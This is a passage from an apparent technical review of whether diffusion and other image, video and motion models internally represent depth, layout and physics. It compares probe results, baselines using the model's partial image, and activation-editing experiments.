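They fitted each classifier on 400 photographs and used another 100 to choose the layer and, for Stable Diffusion, the amount of noise. The scores below are areas under the ROC curve (AUC), in per cent. The AUC is the chance that the classifier gives a higher $s$ to a random pair whose answer is "yes" than to one whose answer is "no", so guessing scores 50.

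| Question about regions A and B | OpenCLIP | DINO | DINOv2 | VQGAN | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is A farther away? | 99.2 | 97.1 | 99.7 | 91.8 | 99.6 |
| Are they on the same plane? | 92.3 | 91.4 | 94.5 | 81.3 | 96.3 |
| Is B the shadow of A? | 94.9 | 92.2 | 95.8 | 89.0 | 95.4 |
| Does B support A? | 90.6 | 90.8 | 92.8 | 84.1 | 92.1 |
| Are they on perpendicular planes? | 71.8 | 71.3 | 82.1 | 62.0 | 86.0 |
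| Are they parts of one object that something in front divides? | 81.2 | 79.9 | 84.4 | 78.4 | 84.8 |
| Are they made of the same material? | 78.7 | 78.8 | 83.5 | 65.5 | 83.6 |

Stable Diffusion and DINOv2 were nearly tied, except on the two questions about planes, where Stable Diffusion led. VQGAN, which also generates images, came last on every question. Its training data can't fully explain this, because DINO was also trained on ImageNet.

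OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, scored 99.2 per cent on depth in Zhan and colleagues' test, although CLIP came last in El Banani and colleagues' table. The two results are compatible because Zhan and colleagues used a much larger version, supplied the outlines of the regions, and kept only pairs in which one region was at least 1.2 times as far away as the other. A readout can also get the order right and the distances badly wrong, for example by putting two chairs that stand 2 and 4 metres from the camera at 2.9 and 3.1 metres.

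The depth scores also lack a baseline for position, which Loos and Linhardt could decode from Stable Diffusion's activations. Indoors, the lower of two regions in an image is often the nearer one, so position alone can help predict depth. Zhan and colleagues compared their models only with random guessing. A baseline using the regions' vertical position and size would have been better, and without it a score of 99.6 per cent is hard to interpret.

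The differences between questions are more useful. A person can usually answer all seven by looking at the photograph, so the photograph contains the information. Yet when the classifier used Stable Diffusion's activations, it answered the depth question almost perfectly and made many more mistakes about materials and divided objects. Some questions may be easier for any system. But even if a network represents a picture well enough to redraw it, a linear classifier may not be able to read everything visible in the picture from the network's activations. The objector therefore has to explain why depth is one of the things it can read.

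### How linear the newer depth scores are

Researchers who build image encoders now report depth scores routinely, and most follow a recipe from *DINOv2* (2023), in which a simple layer on frozen activations sorts distances into 256 bins. *Growing to See* (2026) spells out a current version. For each pixel, the probe computes 256 weighted sums $s_i$, one for each bin, replaces negative sums with zero, adds 0.1, and takes a weighted mean of the bins' distances $c_i$:

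$$\hat d = \frac{\sum_i c_i\,(\max(0, s_i) + 0.1)}{\sum_i (\max(0, s_i) + 0.1)}$$

If there are only two bins, at 2 and 6 metres, with sums of 0.9 and −0.5, their weights are 1.0 and 0.1, and the predicted depth is about 2.36 metres.

People call this a linear probe, but it can do things that a weighted sum cannot. In the two-pixel world, suppose it has one bin for "near" with a constant sum of 100, and two bins for "far" with sums of $10{,}000\,(x_1 - x_2)$ and $10{,}000\,(x_2 - x_1)$. If the pixels match, both "far" sums are zero and the answer is "near". If they differ, one of the "far" sums is 10,000 and the answer is "far". The probe itself computes the two contrast detectors, so it can read the label straight from the pixels, from which a logistic readout got no usable information. It still reads one position at a time, but its scores are not directly comparable with those of Chen and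 colleagues' probes.

Scores obtained with the recipe can be compared. *DINOv3* (2025) reports lower errors than DINOv2 on both NYU Depth V2 and the street scenes of KITTI, and higher errors than either for models trained on captions. Encoders that never generate a picture are therefore still improving as sources of depth. According to *Last-Layer-Centric Feature Recombination* (2026), several leading depth estimators, including the Depth Anything series, start from the weights of DINO models. Anyone who repeats Chen and colleagues' experiment with labels from one of these estimators should be careful about including DINO encoders in the comparison, because their shared origin alone may make them agree with the labels.

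The layers a probe reads can matter as much as the model. *Patch-Level Kernel Alignment for Dense Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) reports errors on NYU Depth V2 for linear probes that read either one layer or four. DINOv2R is DINOv2 with extra inputs called registers, and NeCo and PaKA are versions of DINOv2R with further training.

| Model | Error with one layer (metres) | Error with four layers (metres) |
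|---|---|---|
| PaKA | 0.443 | 0.426 |
| DINOv2R | 0.452 | 0.446 |
| NeCo | 0.455 | 0.458 |
| DINOv2 | 0.461 | 0.435 |
| DINO | 0.996 | 0.587 |

When the probe reads four layers instead of one, DINOv2 moves from fourth place to second. DINO improves far more, with its error falling from 0.535 metres above DINOv2's to 0.152 metres above, so more than two thirds of the one-layer gap came from which layers the probe read. Someone who saw only the one-layer scores might have mistaken DINO for a counterexample, a good image model that hardly encodes depth.

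### The same point from another angle

A depth map describes surfaces from one viewpoint. El Banani and colleagues argue that a network that represents three-dimensional structure should also represent a point on an object in a similar way when the camera moves. To test this, they took two pictures of the same object and, without fitting a probe, matched each position in one picture with the position in the other that had the most similar activations. They kept the 1,000 most distinctive matches and counted those in which both positions showed nearly the same point on the object.

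When two views of an object were less than 30 degrees apart, Stable Diffusion's best layer and DINOv2's last layer each got 91 per cent of the matches right. Between 90 and 120 degrees, Stable Diffusion fell to 11 per cent and DINOv2 to 32 per cent. On pictures of chairs, Stable Diffusion matched legs with legs and seat corners with seat corners, but often chose the wrong leg, as if the activations recorded "chair leg, on the right of the picture". El Banani and colleagues suspect a link between these mistakes and a known fault of systems that use image generators to build three-dimensional objects, where an animal sometimes comes out with several faces.

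The choice of layer reverses rankings here too. El Banani and colleagues ran matching tests on ScanNet, a collection of indoor videos with measured depth, using features from four stages of each network. For small camera movements, Stable Diffusion and DINOv2 scored 66 and 47 per cent respectively at the second stage, but 14 and 37 per cent at the fourth. *DINOcular* (2026) applies the same tests to a new encoder.

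El Banani and colleagues, who measured depth in two dozen networks, infer from these results that the models' representations are consistent across similar views but not three-dimensionally consistent. They suggest that the models may have learned separate descriptions for separate views, as some theories of human shape perception propose people do. Or the models may just be "good 'image models'", with features that suffice for estimating visible surfaces. This second explanation is the objection in almost the same words.

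However, the matching test is poorly suited to testing whether a network encodes depth. When a camera moves around a chair, its distance from each leg changes. Activations that recorded this distance perfectly would differ between the two pictures, which would make the legs harder to match. The poor results are therefore evidence against a description of the scene that stays the same from every viewpoint, but not against a representation of depth.

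### Depth from a video generator

Stable Diffusion 2.1 is an old generator, and a better one might change the comparison. In *Gen4U*, King, Mahendran and colleagues (2026) tested Veo 3, Google's video generator. They added noise to the latents of real videos, gave the model a generic prompt such as "A video of a scene", and ran it once, without generating anything. A readout with about 23 million adjustable weights then predicted depth on ScanNet. The best combination of layer and noise level had an average relative error of 0.075, or 30 centimetres for a wall 4 metres away. The best earlier result they cite for a frozen video model was 0.084, from 4DS, a family of encoders trained to fill in hidden parts of videos.

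Veo 3's and DINOv2's activations gave about equally accurate estimates of how the camera had moved during a clip, with errors of 1.10 and 1.08. So a leading generator beats one non-generative model on depth and ties with another on camera movement. Veo 3 is proprietary and the paper does not state its size, so it is hard to tell whether its advantage on depth comes from generation or scale. A video model can also use parallax, the way near things shift more than far ones as the camera moves, which no single picture contains.

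King and colleagues found the lowest depth error about 80 per cent of the way through the network. Zhan and colleagues likewise got their best results from a middle layer of Stable Diffusion's upsampling half. They attributed the outermost layer's worse results to its closeness to the noise that the network predicts. If depth were readable merely because activations determine the picture, we would expect the layers next to the output to do at least as well.

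### Getting a generator to draw depth

In *StyleGAN knows Normal, Depth, Albedo, and More* (2023), Bhattad, McKee and colleagues used the generator itself as the readout. StyleGAN, an older kind of generator, turns a list of latent variables into a picture in a single pass. They looked for an offset to add to those variables that would make StyleGAN output a depth map of the scene instead of the picture. They found one, as well as others for surface direction and shading. They also found image transformations that no such offset would produce, and concluded that StyleGAN is "not a generic image regression engine". Like Hewitt and Liang's control, this shows that the method can fail. But the objection is only about depth, so it could still hold even if some other transformations are hard to obtain.

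Du, Kolkin and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Models*, extended the idea to several kinds of generator using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a network's weight matrices unchanged and adds to each the product of two thin matrices. A rank-2 addition to a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix has 4,000 adjustable numbers instead of a million. Du and colleagues trained these additions to make each generator output depth maps, using labels from the depth estimator ZoeDepth. They needed as few as 250 labelled pictures, and the additions to Stable Diffusion could be as small as 0.04 per cent of the model's own weight count.

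LoRA is a much stronger readout than a linear probe, since it alters many layers and uses the rest of the generator to produce the depth map. Its success shows that a small change can turn the network's existing calculations into a depth estimate, but the network may not have computed depth before that change.

Among face generators, those that made better images also yielded more accurate depth. Du and colleagues measured image quality with FID, a score for how closely generated pictures match real ones statistically. The share of pixels with a decoded depth within a factor of 1.25 of the label was 62 per cent for VQGAN, 91 per cent for StyleGAN-v2 and 94 per cent for StyleGAN-XL. The researchers also report the same trend across three versions of Stable Diffusion. When StyleGAN-XL was trained on ImageNet's far more varied pictures, its images were poor and the share fell to 38 per cent.

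Du and colleagues class the ImageNet result as a failure and a version of Stable Diffusion with 41 per cent as a success. These classifications make sense only if the percentages can't be compared across kinds of picture, which is plausible, because portraits all have much the same depth map. The link between depth and quality therefore rests on a few models within each group. Both sides would also predict this link, the objector because a better representation of pictures should yield more depth, and the defender because a better model of space should yield better pictures. A more mundane explanation is that ZoeDepth makes more mistakes on bad pictures, so the labels for bad generators are harder to learn.

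### Does "any" survive?

Chen and colleagues claimed that Stable Diffusion has a model of scenes, not that only generators have one. A defender can accept that DINOv2 and DeiT III yield depth too, and suggest that all of these networks learned something about space. The suggestion isn't far-fetched, since a network that can separate size from distance can more easily recognise the same chair at 2 metres and at 10. But the defender can then no longer treat decodable depth as a sign of what a network needs in order to make pictures, because DeiT III, a classifier, yields depth without making any.

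The evidence is weaker for the strong form of the objection, because MAE's error was twice DINOv2's with the same probe and photographs. A different readout might decode depth better from MAE, which is a reasonable guess given DINO's improvement from one layer to four. MAE also had the smallest error of Ding's eight models at unfamiliar camera positions, so it does encode some geometry. But the more freely the objector can choose the readout, the closer the objection gets to the trivial claim about readouts of unlimited complexity.

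The claim that many good image representations yield depth is well supported, and that is almost enough for the weak form of the objection. But the evidence still doesn't show how often the same probe succeeds on good image models that do not represent space. El Banani and colleagues' table would provide that rate if those models could be identified, but nobody has an independent way to do so. A long list of encoders with readable depth may therefore consist of false positives or of networks that learned about space.

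## Whether activations hold more than the model's own partial image

Comparing networks with each other cannot settle which of them represent space, but defenders of depth probing have another argument that needs only one network. If a probe can decode the layout from a diffusion model's activations at an early denoising step, when the unfinished picture still shows almost nothing, the probe can hardly be getting the layout from the picture.

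### Layout by step 5

Chen and colleagues' probes improved steeply over the first five of 15 steps and then levelled off. The depth error had fallen to 0.53 by step 5 and was 0.47 at the end. In one example, a probe outlined the salient object at step 2, although TRACER could not find it in the picture decoded at that step. In another, a probe recovered the layout of a hotel room by step 5, but MiDaS could not do so from the unfinished picture until step 11.

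A third of the way through generation, a weighted sum of activations can predict much of the finished depth map. This is a real discovery about how early the layout becomes readable. The comparison with MiDaS and TRACER is also meant to show that the layout was in the activations before it was in the picture, but the comparison is badly uneven for that purpose.

MiDaS was trained on natural images without this kind of noise. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, fitted a separate probe for every layer and step, so the step-5 probe was trained on 246 examples of activations from that step.

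Another difference is that the probe's labels came from the finished picture, so it learned to forecast, while MiDaS only describes the picture it receives. If the generator usually turns a certain kind of smudge into a distant wall, then unlike MiDaS, a fitted probe can learn that pattern.

Chen and colleagues also ran MiDaS on a noisier image than they needed to. They decoded the latent that each step passes to the next, which is still mostly noise in the early steps. By then the network has already predicted the noise, and subtracting it from the latent gives a much better estimate of the final image.

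At step 15, MiDaS has zero error on the finished picture because the labels are its own output, while the probe is still off by 0.47. Their error curves must therefore cross at some earlier step. Which step that is depends on how much noise affects each readout, as well as on where the information is.

### A fairer rival

The model's own partial image is the clean-sample estimate, computed from the noisy latent and the predicted noise. A network trained to minimise squared error does best by predicting the average of all the clean latents that could have produced the noisy one, so early estimates tend to be blurred. For example, if a lamp could still end up on either side of a bed, the estimate contains a faint lamp on both sides.

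Conditional probing can show whether the activations hold more than the estimate, which serves as the baseline. The gain is the rise in R² when a readout of the estimate also receives the activations. For a fair comparison, the readouts with and without the activations should come from the same family and be tuned equally.

Activations can hold more information about the scene than the model's current estimate of the image, as the two-pixel world shows. Suppose the prompt settles whether the scene is "far" (the pixels differ) or "near" (they match), but the latent is still pure noise, so neither pixel is decided. The possible pictures are 0, 1 and 1, 0 for a "far" prompt, and 0, 0 and 1, 1 for a "near" prompt. Both pairs average to 0.5, 0.5, so the estimate is the same in both cases and no readout of it can tell them apart. A readout of the activations could, because the network has received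 the prompt. As the latent gets cleaner, the estimate approaches one particular picture and the activations' advantage shrinks to zero.

### What happened in motion generators

Ghorbani ran this test on models that generate human movement. Motion suits the test well because one can calculate a movement's physics exactly from the joint positions, without an estimator such as MiDaS.

One of the labels is balance. A moving body can be stable even when its centre of mass is not above its feet, so Ghorbani used a standard correction from biomechanics that takes speed into account:

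$$x = c + \frac{\dot c}{\sqrt{g/h}}$$

Here $c$ is the position of the centre of mass on the floor plan, $\dot c$ is its velocity, $h$ is its height and $g$ is gravity. For someone walking at 1 metre per second with a centre of mass 1 metre up, the corrected point lies about 32 centimetres ahead of the centre of mass. The label is the distance from this point to the edge of the area under the feet, positive inside that area and negative outside it.

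Ghorbani tested a model called MotionDiffuse and two versions of another called MDM, one that takes 50 denoising steps and one that takes 1,000. MDM predicts the clean motion directly, while MotionDiffuse predicts the noise, as Stable Diffusion does. Each model generated four motions for each of 250 prompts with each of three random seeds, for a total of 9,000 motions. Ghorbani recorded activations and estimates during generation.

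The table gives R² for the balance of the finished motion, predicted 20 per cent of the way through denoising.

| Readout | MDM, 50 steps | MotionDiffuse |
|---|---|---|
| Balance calculated directly from the estimate | 0.784 | 0.124 |
| Weighted sum of the estimate's features | 0.767 | 0.583 |
| Weighted sum of one layer's activations | 0.850 | 0.620 |
| Tuned readout of that layer | 0.863 | 0.700 |
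| Tuned readout of the estimate | 0.889 | 0.823 |
| Tuned readout of both | 0.889 | 0.823 |

With tuned readouts, the estimate predicted balance better than the layer did, and adding the layer to the estimate gained 0.000. To tune them, Ghorbani tried weighted sums and several small neural networks and kept whichever predicted best on prompts set aside for that choice. From the first three rows alone, the layers would seem to contain more information about balance than the estimate does.

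Some of the estimate's lead on MDM came from extra inputs. Its tuned readout also received physical quantities calculated from the estimate, such as foot contacts and balance itself. Without them, a tuned network scored 0.869, about level with the layer. These quantities add no information, but they reduce how much the readout has to compute, much as hand-made texture measurements do for depth.

The MotionDiffuse column is more worrying for the timing argument. A direct calculation from the estimate scored only 0.124, which made the estimate look almost useless, but a fitted readout of the same numbers reached 0.823. At this step almost nothing of the clean motion survives in the noisy input ($\bar\alpha_t$ is about 0.002), so calculating the estimate magnifies errors in the predicted noise roughly 20 times. The scores probably differ so much because a direct calculation keeps those errors,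 while a fitted readout can learn to correct for them. MiDaS could fail on an early estimate from Stable Diffusion in the same way, even if a fitted readout could recover the layout.

To check that the test was sensitive enough for a result of zero to be informative, Ghorbani added a faint signal to MDM's activations that should have raised R² by 0.005. The measured gain was 0.013, because the tuned readouts extracted more from the signal than a weighted sum would. For the layer's unaltered activations, the 95 per cent interval for the gain ran from −0.001 to 0.001.

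### The exception

The activations did hold more information than the model's own partial image about how fast jumping bodies fall. Ghorbani measured the fall rate by fitting a parabola to the height of the body's centre of mass while it was in the air. In a real jump, the body should accelerate downward at 9.81 metres per second squared.

When denoising was 20 per cent complete, a tuned readout of the 50-step model's estimate predicted the final fall rate with an R² of 0.351. Adding a layer's activations to the readout raised the R² to 0.428, a gain of about 0.08. The 1,000-step model showed a similar gain. On MotionDiffuse, the gain was only 0.025, and it disappeared in one of two repeat fits.

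The gain stayed the same when both readouts also received the text, so it did not come from the prompt. In 92 per cent of the frames in which the body was falling in the finished video, the estimate already showed it in the air. The layer still added 0.069 in those frames, so the gain was not just information about when the jump would happen. Averaging in early estimates may partly explain the gain, since averaging jumps that leave the ground at different moments can flatten the arc, but Ghorbani does not know which computation carries the signal.

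Even here, the naive comparison overstated the real gain about threefold, with a linear probe on the layer beating the fall rate calculated from the estimate by 0.22. The real gain also fell to 0.043 at 40 per cent of denoising and below 0.02 by 60 per cent.

This is a preprint by a single researcher, and its models generate moving skeletons, so its numbers may not carry over to pictures. Every label in the study follows exactly from the joint positions, but a picture doesn't fully determine depth, so reading out an image generator's estimate of it is harder, and tuning a readout properly might take far more data. Ghorbani also points out that a stronger readout could find something in the layers that these readouts missed.

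The amount of training data affects the comparison. With only 25 training prompts, the simple calculation from MDM's estimate (0.783) beat the tuned readouts of both the estimate (0.757) and the layer (0.617). With 50 or more, the tuned readout of the estimate beat that of the layer every time. Chen and colleagues had 246 training pictures, and a comparison of that size could easily give the wrong ranking.

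### Five checks

Ghorbani turns these results into advice for anyone who wants to claim that a generator knows more than it shows:

1. Read the clean-sample estimate as carefully as the activations and report what the activations add. Plant a known signal to show that the test would have noticed one.
2. Score predictions among samples that share a prompt or a scene, so that recognising the prompt cannot produce the result. Report how the comparison changes with the amount of training data.
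3. Try simple fixed transformations of the input before concluding that it lacks a property.
4. Find out what the variation in the label consists of. In Ghorbani's main data, a score for "gravity" mostly measured whether a body was floating or falling, which the estimate already showed.
5. If the aim is to abandon bad samples early, compare the probe with a score computed from the decoded estimate, and report how much a perfect detector would save.

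The fifth check concerns engineering. Ghorbani had hoped to save computation by stopping motions in which the body would end up floating. On the 50-step model, a simple rule that checked the estimate for floating saved between 3.4 and 6.7 per cent. Even a perfect detector would have saved at most 14.9 per cent.

The fourth check also applies to depth. If much of the variation in depth maps comes from the ground being near the bottom of the picture, an early probe can score fairly well before the model has determined anything about the particular scene.

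### Hidden physics in video generators

The boldest claims about hidden knowledge come from studies of video. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* starts from real videos, some of which show impossible events such as an object vanishing. The researchers ran each generator's sampling process backwards, from the clean latent towards noise, and recorded the activations along the way. Linear probes on the smallest model, a 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan, distinguished possible from impossible videos with 81 per cent accuracy on average. Probes on V-JEPA 2, a video encoder trained to predict hidden content, reached 71 per cent. Probes on the clean latents scored between 48 and 53 per cent, about chance, so the researchers concluded that the diffusion model constructs the signal.

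Ghorbani rebuilt the test on the clean latent with IntPhys, one of the two video collections the study had used. The first version averaged the latent over the whole clip, as the original description suggested. Averaging discards the order of the frames, so a clip in which a ball is visible for the first half and then vanishes has the same average frame as one in which the ball appears halfway through.

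A linear readout could tell the possible version of a scene from the impossible one 78 per cent of the time when it used the absolute size of the change from one frame to the next in each cell of a coarse 4 by 4 grid. Keeping the frames in order was not enough to help. Choosing the best readout on one third of the videos and testing it on the rest gave the same result, so this was not just luck from trying many transformations.

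The 78 per cent is not comparable with the 81 per cent, because choosing between two versions of a scene is easier than judging a single video. On single videos, Ghorbani's best readout reached only 62 per cent. The transformer may well make plausibility much easier to read than the latent does. Ghorbani accepts that, and disputes only the claim that the latent lacked the information. The latent cannot have lacked it, because running the sampler backwards computes every activation from the clean latent and the prompt.

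*The Invisible Hand of Physics* also reports that when the sampler was run backwards in 20 large steps instead of 100 small ones, the videos could still be reconstructed with only mild loss of quality, but the probe's accuracy fell from 82 to 57 per cent. The paper takes this as evidence that the signal belongs to the exact path the model would follow with infinitely small steps. A more mundane explanation is that large steps put the network on noisy latents unlike those it learned from. On either explanation, a process can preserve a video well and still leave its plausibility hard to read from the activations along the way, which counts against the simplest version of the objection.

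In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) probed for quantities rather than yes-or-no judgements. They used a physics simulator to render 200 videos each of balls rolling, colliding and flying through the air. They added noise to the videos' latents and ran each of three video generators once on the noisy latents and the clean first frame. They then used ridge regression (a weighted sum with a penalty on large weights) to predict speed, direction, gravity and other quantities from the activations around the ball.

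At the highest noise level, where the signal's amplitude is about one hundredth of the noise's, a probe on the input did no better than chance, but probes on the activations of Wan 2.1 and CogVideoX-1.5 could already read the speed and direction of a rolling ball. Probes on Open-Sora 2.0 could do so only with much less noise in the input. For gravity, probes on the activations of all three models still did much better than probes on the input at the lowest noise level tested. The R² for gravity was between 0.07 and 0.12 for a probe on a single frame of the clean latent, compared with 0.41 to 0.81 for probes on the activations. Kneifl and colleagues concluded that the transformer constructs physical information during denoising.

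The transformer seems to construct the ball's direction in the everyday sense of the word, since it combines evidence from many frames and stores the result where the ball is. But the direction must already have been in the noisy input, because the first frame cannot reveal it and the researchers left the prompt empty. A Wan clip of this size has a latent of about two million numbers, so a pattern too faint to see in any one number can still be recoverable from many.

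Kneifl and colleagues' baseline was also weaker than it looks. To treat the input and the activations alike, they averaged both over a disc that followed the ball, and for gravity they also averaged over time. In the latent, this discards the ball's position in each frame, which is needed to calculate how fast it falls. Activations inside the disc can encode the ball's path, so they lose much less. A readout that located the ball in each frame and fitted a parabola would very likely find gravity in the clean latent too. Ding's comparison with input readouts had the same weakness, because those readouts saw only small squares in the middle of each sphere.

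Kneifl and colleagues tested the probes on new scenes, with a can instead of a ball, a different floor, another camera angle or five balls instead of two. Unchanged, the probes mostly failed, with a median R² of 0.16. After the researchers adjusted only the scale and offset on ten videos from the new scene, the median rose to 0.88 for Wan and 0.91 for CogVideoX, but only to 0.30 for Open-Sora. So in Wan and CogVideoX, the probes relied on more than the look of one scene.

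Neither video study used the model's clean-sample estimate as a baseline. At the noise level where Kneifl and colleagues' input probe failed, that estimate may already show a ball rolling in the right direction. They nearly acknowledge this problem for quantities a probe can read from the clean latent, such as speed, writing that these "cannot distinguish a model that denoises well from one that makes physics decodable".

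### What the prompt and the noise already fix

A probe on early activations might also be picking up information from the prompt. In *CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion*, Braunstein, Toneva and Ilg (2025) investigated where the information that probes find in Stable Diffusion comes from. They used 1,000 nouns, such as "bear", as prompts. For each noun, they used people's answers, on a scale from 1 to 5, to 229 questions, such as whether it is dangerous. They fitted ridge regressions to predict these answers from the layers of CLIP, the text encoder, and from the diffusion network at each of 50 denoising steps.

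The probes' predictions were most accurate in the last layers of CLIP, before any denoising. Nearly all the probes on the diffusion network's final output (99.74 per cent) also beat chance, so probing only that output might have suggested that information such as the danger of bears originated in the diffusion network. Braunstein and colleagues concluded that CLIP supplies the meaning and the diffusion process turns it into a picture.

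The ratings are assigned to words, so every picture of a bear has the same label, and the diffusion network cannot add any information about that label beyond what the word contains. Two pictures from the same prompt can, however, have quite different depth maps, so the study does not show that depth comes from the text.

The prompt must still account for some of the step-5 result. "A portrait of a woman" suggests a near figure in the middle of the frame, and "a long avenue" suggests a far point near the centre. A probe that identified the kind of scene from the prompt could predict a typical depth map for it at the first step. Chen and colleagues generated every picture from a different prompt, so their data contain no pictures that share one. It would take several pictures per prompt to find out how much of the step-5 result remains once every readout is given the prompt.

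Chen and colleagues used a sampler that adds no fresh noise along the way, so the starting noise and the prompt together determine the finished picture. At step 2 the latent has changed very little, and the activations depend on almost the same noise. How much of the layout a simple readout could recover from that noise is an empirical question. If coarse features of the noise, such as which corner is brighter, predicted where the objects would go, then the network would have contributed less to an outline at step 2 than it seems to have. One could test this by holding the prompt fixed, generating many pictures from different noise, and fitting a readout to predict depth from the noise alone.

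### The same test for depth

None of the studies that Ghorbani reviews, including Chen and colleagues', compares a probe with an equally tuned readout of the clean-sample estimate. The closest image study is a 2026 one by Guo and colleagues on text-to-image models. According to Ghorbani, probes on early denoising signals predicted the quality of the finished image better than an off-the-shelf evaluator applied to the decoded estimate. That study used the right partial image, but the evaluator, like MiDaS, had not been trained on half-finished images.

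The experiment would not be difficult to set up for depth in Stable Diffusion. A researcher would generate, say, ten pictures for each of several hundred prompts and save the activations and the estimate at every step. MiDaS would label the finished pictures, as before. The readouts of the estimate should include a small network that takes the whole latent as input, and a version of MiDaS fine-tuned on decoded estimates from that step. The researcher would then add the activations as inputs, keep the same tuning procedure, and measure the gain among pictures that share a prompt.

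The steps before the middle would be the most useful for testing whether activations hold more depth information than the partial image. At the final step, activations can't do better than the image, because the labels come from running MiDaS on the finished picture, and running it again reproduces them perfectly.

A clear gain at step 5 would restore the timing argument, because it would mean that the activations contained depth information that even a well-trained readout could not find in the model's partial image. The objector could then no longer attribute the probe's success to that image. The fall rate of jumps shows that such gains exist, though the one Ghorbani found was small and brief.

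If the gain were zero, defenders would lose the claim that the model represents the layout before it appears in the partial image. They could fairly object that a neural network applied to the estimate might compute depth itself, a problem linear probes are meant to avoid. With linear probes, adding Ghorbani's layers to the estimate did improve predictions of balance and flight, by up to 0.02 in MDM and by 0.05 to 0.07 in MotionDiffuse. Defenders could therefore still hold that the network puts depth into a form a linear probe can use, even if the partial image already contains the same depth in a form that is harder to decode.

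## Whether changing the activations answers the objection

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that depth can be decoded from a network's activations, so Chen and colleagues' evidence that Stable Diffusion uses depth comes from their experiments that changed the activations.

A critic can adapt the objection to interventions. The activations determine the picture, so for any depth map the generator can produce, some change to the activations must produce it, just as some readout must recover depth if its complexity is unlimited. An intervention is therefore informative only if the researchers chose the change by a method that could easily have failed.

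### How the 2023 interventions worked

Chen and colleagues started with a finished picture and its TRACER mask. They shifted the mask by a random 90 to 120 pixels to the left or right, and by another 90 to 120 pixels up or down. The shifted mask was the target. They then generated the picture again with the same prompt and starting noise, and intervened along the way:

1. They paused the network at a self-attention layer, before the layer passed on its activations.
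2. They applied that layer's probe to the activations and measured how far its output was from the target.
3. They calculated how to change each activation to reduce the mismatch, and repeated small changes until the probe's output matched the target. The probe's weights stayed fixed.
4. They put the changed activations back and let generation continue.

With $a$ for the activations, $p$ for the probe, $d'$ for the target and $\mathcal{L}$ for the mismatch, each small change follows the gradient

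$$g = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(a), d')}{\partial a}$$

Later layers and steps build on what they receive, so each edit also affected everything that came after it.

For the mask, the researchers edited the nine self-attention layers in the enlarging half of the network at each of the first five steps. For depth, they shifted the whole depth map, filled the gap with values from the map's edge, and edited all 16 self-attention layers at the first three steps. In preliminary tests, editing more steps made almost no difference. They drew five random targets for each of the 371 test pictures, for about 1,855 edits of each kind, and scored the new pictures with TRACER and MiDaS.

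| Edited property | Measure | Unedited picture against target | Edited picture against target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency mask | Median Dice (higher is better) | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Depth map | Median RMSE (lower is better) | 1.02 | 0.63 |

The edits could not realistically have produced a perfect match, because the probes that steered them were imperfect. If we treat the probes' step-5 scores (0.84 for the mask and 0.53 for depth) as rough limits, the edits achieved about 60 per cent of the possible improvement for the mask and 80 per cent for depth.

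On the project's web page, Chen and colleagues describe the edit as a shift along the axis that the probe found, which is only approximately right. In the earlier example, a position has activations 2, −1 and 0.5 and the probe's weights are 0.4, 0.1 and 1, so the probe predicts a depth of 1.2. The smallest change that raises the prediction to 2.7 is a shift along this axis, which adds a multiple of the weights to the activations and gives roughly 2.51, −0.87 and 1.78. But the researchers used an optimiser called Adam, which divides each activation's step by the typical size of its gradient. For a linear probe, this cancels the size of the weight, so all three activations move equally far, to 3, 0 and 1.5. The prediction is again 2.7, but the second activation, which hardly affects the prediction, has changed as much as the third. In a layer with 1,280 activations per position, such an edit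 may change many that have little to do with depth.

### What the matching pictures show

Chen and colleagues compared the edited pictures with unedited ones, not with pictures that had received random edits of the same size. Size matters because the nine layers edited for the mask contain about 6.9 million activations, so over five steps the researchers could change about 34 million numbers to move one object.

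Damage alone can improve the mask score. If an edit spoiled a picture so badly that TRACER marked every pixel as salient, the Dice would be about 0.58 by the earlier estimate of object size, compared with 0.46 for the unedited pictures. But the median of 0.69 is higher than both, and there is no reason to expect random damage to move an object up and to the left when the target lies there. Flattening the scene would not explain the depth result either. If the original and shifted maps have a correlation of at least 0.5, a featureless depth map would have an error of 1.02 or more. A random control would probably not overturn the findings, but it would show how much of the improvement depends on the directions the probes found.

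The estimators are another weak point, since MiDaS and TRACER supplied both the targets and the scores. Suppose MiDaS tends to assign large distances to blurred areas. The probe would have learned this tendency from its labels, the edit might add blur wherever the target is far away, and the edit would then score well with MiDaS. Scoring the pictures with a different depth estimator, or asking people which parts look nearer, would guard against this.

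The most serious difficulty is that changing what a picture shows also changes its measured depth. A generator might record only what to paint at each position, with one activation for gravel and one for sky. If gravel is usually near and sky is usually far in its pictures, a probe for inverse depth will give gravel a positive weight and sky a negative one. To bring a patch nearer, a researcher would raise the gravel activation and lower the sky activation. The generator would then paint gravel there, and MiDaS would measure a nearby surface. The intervention would succeed by every measure in the 2023 experiment, even though the generator has no quantity that represents distance.

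Shifting a whole depth map is an especially poor way to distinguish a generator that models space from one that slides its content across the canvas. With a focal length of 500 pixels, a shift of 100 pixels is roughly equivalent to turning the camera by 11 degrees. Turning the camera leaves most distances nearly unchanged and reveals no new side of any object, so the two generators should produce similar pictures.

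With the saliency mask, the two should differ, but the wrong one can score higher. Suppose a dog stands on a level floor with its paws 200 pixels below the horizon, which for a camera 1.5 metres up puts it 3.75 metres away. The target mask moves the dog up by 100 pixels but keeps its original size. If the floor and horizon stay in place, the dog is now 7.5 metres away and should look half as tall and half as wide. A correctly shrunken dog inside the target mask would cover a quarter of its area and get a Dice score of 0.4, while a dog of unchanged size would get 1. The generator could avoid the conflict by moving the horizon as well, but nobody has measured how often it did. Some of the shortfall from 1 may therefore come from pictures with correct perspective.

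Defenders can still firmly conclude that later layers use the information the probes found. Chen and colleagues picked the targets at random before generating the new pictures, and the pictures moved toward them. This would not have happened if later layers had made no use of that information, as when the next layer multiplies the AND and OR units by zero. Critics therefore have to grant more than that depth is decodable, but the imaginary gravel-and-sky generator would pass the same test.

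### Steering with a readout

Engineers have other ways of making a diffusion model hit a chosen target, and some of them use no probe. Bansal, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Guidance for Diffusion Models*, steered Stable Diffusion with off-the-shelf networks that had never had access to its activations. At each denoising step they decoded the clean-sample estimate into a picture, ran an outside network $f$ on it, and measured the mismatch $\ell$ with a target $c$. They then altered the predicted noise:

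$$\hat\epsilon' = \hat\epsilon + s_t\, \nabla_{z_t}\, \ell\big(c, f(\hat z_0)\big)$$

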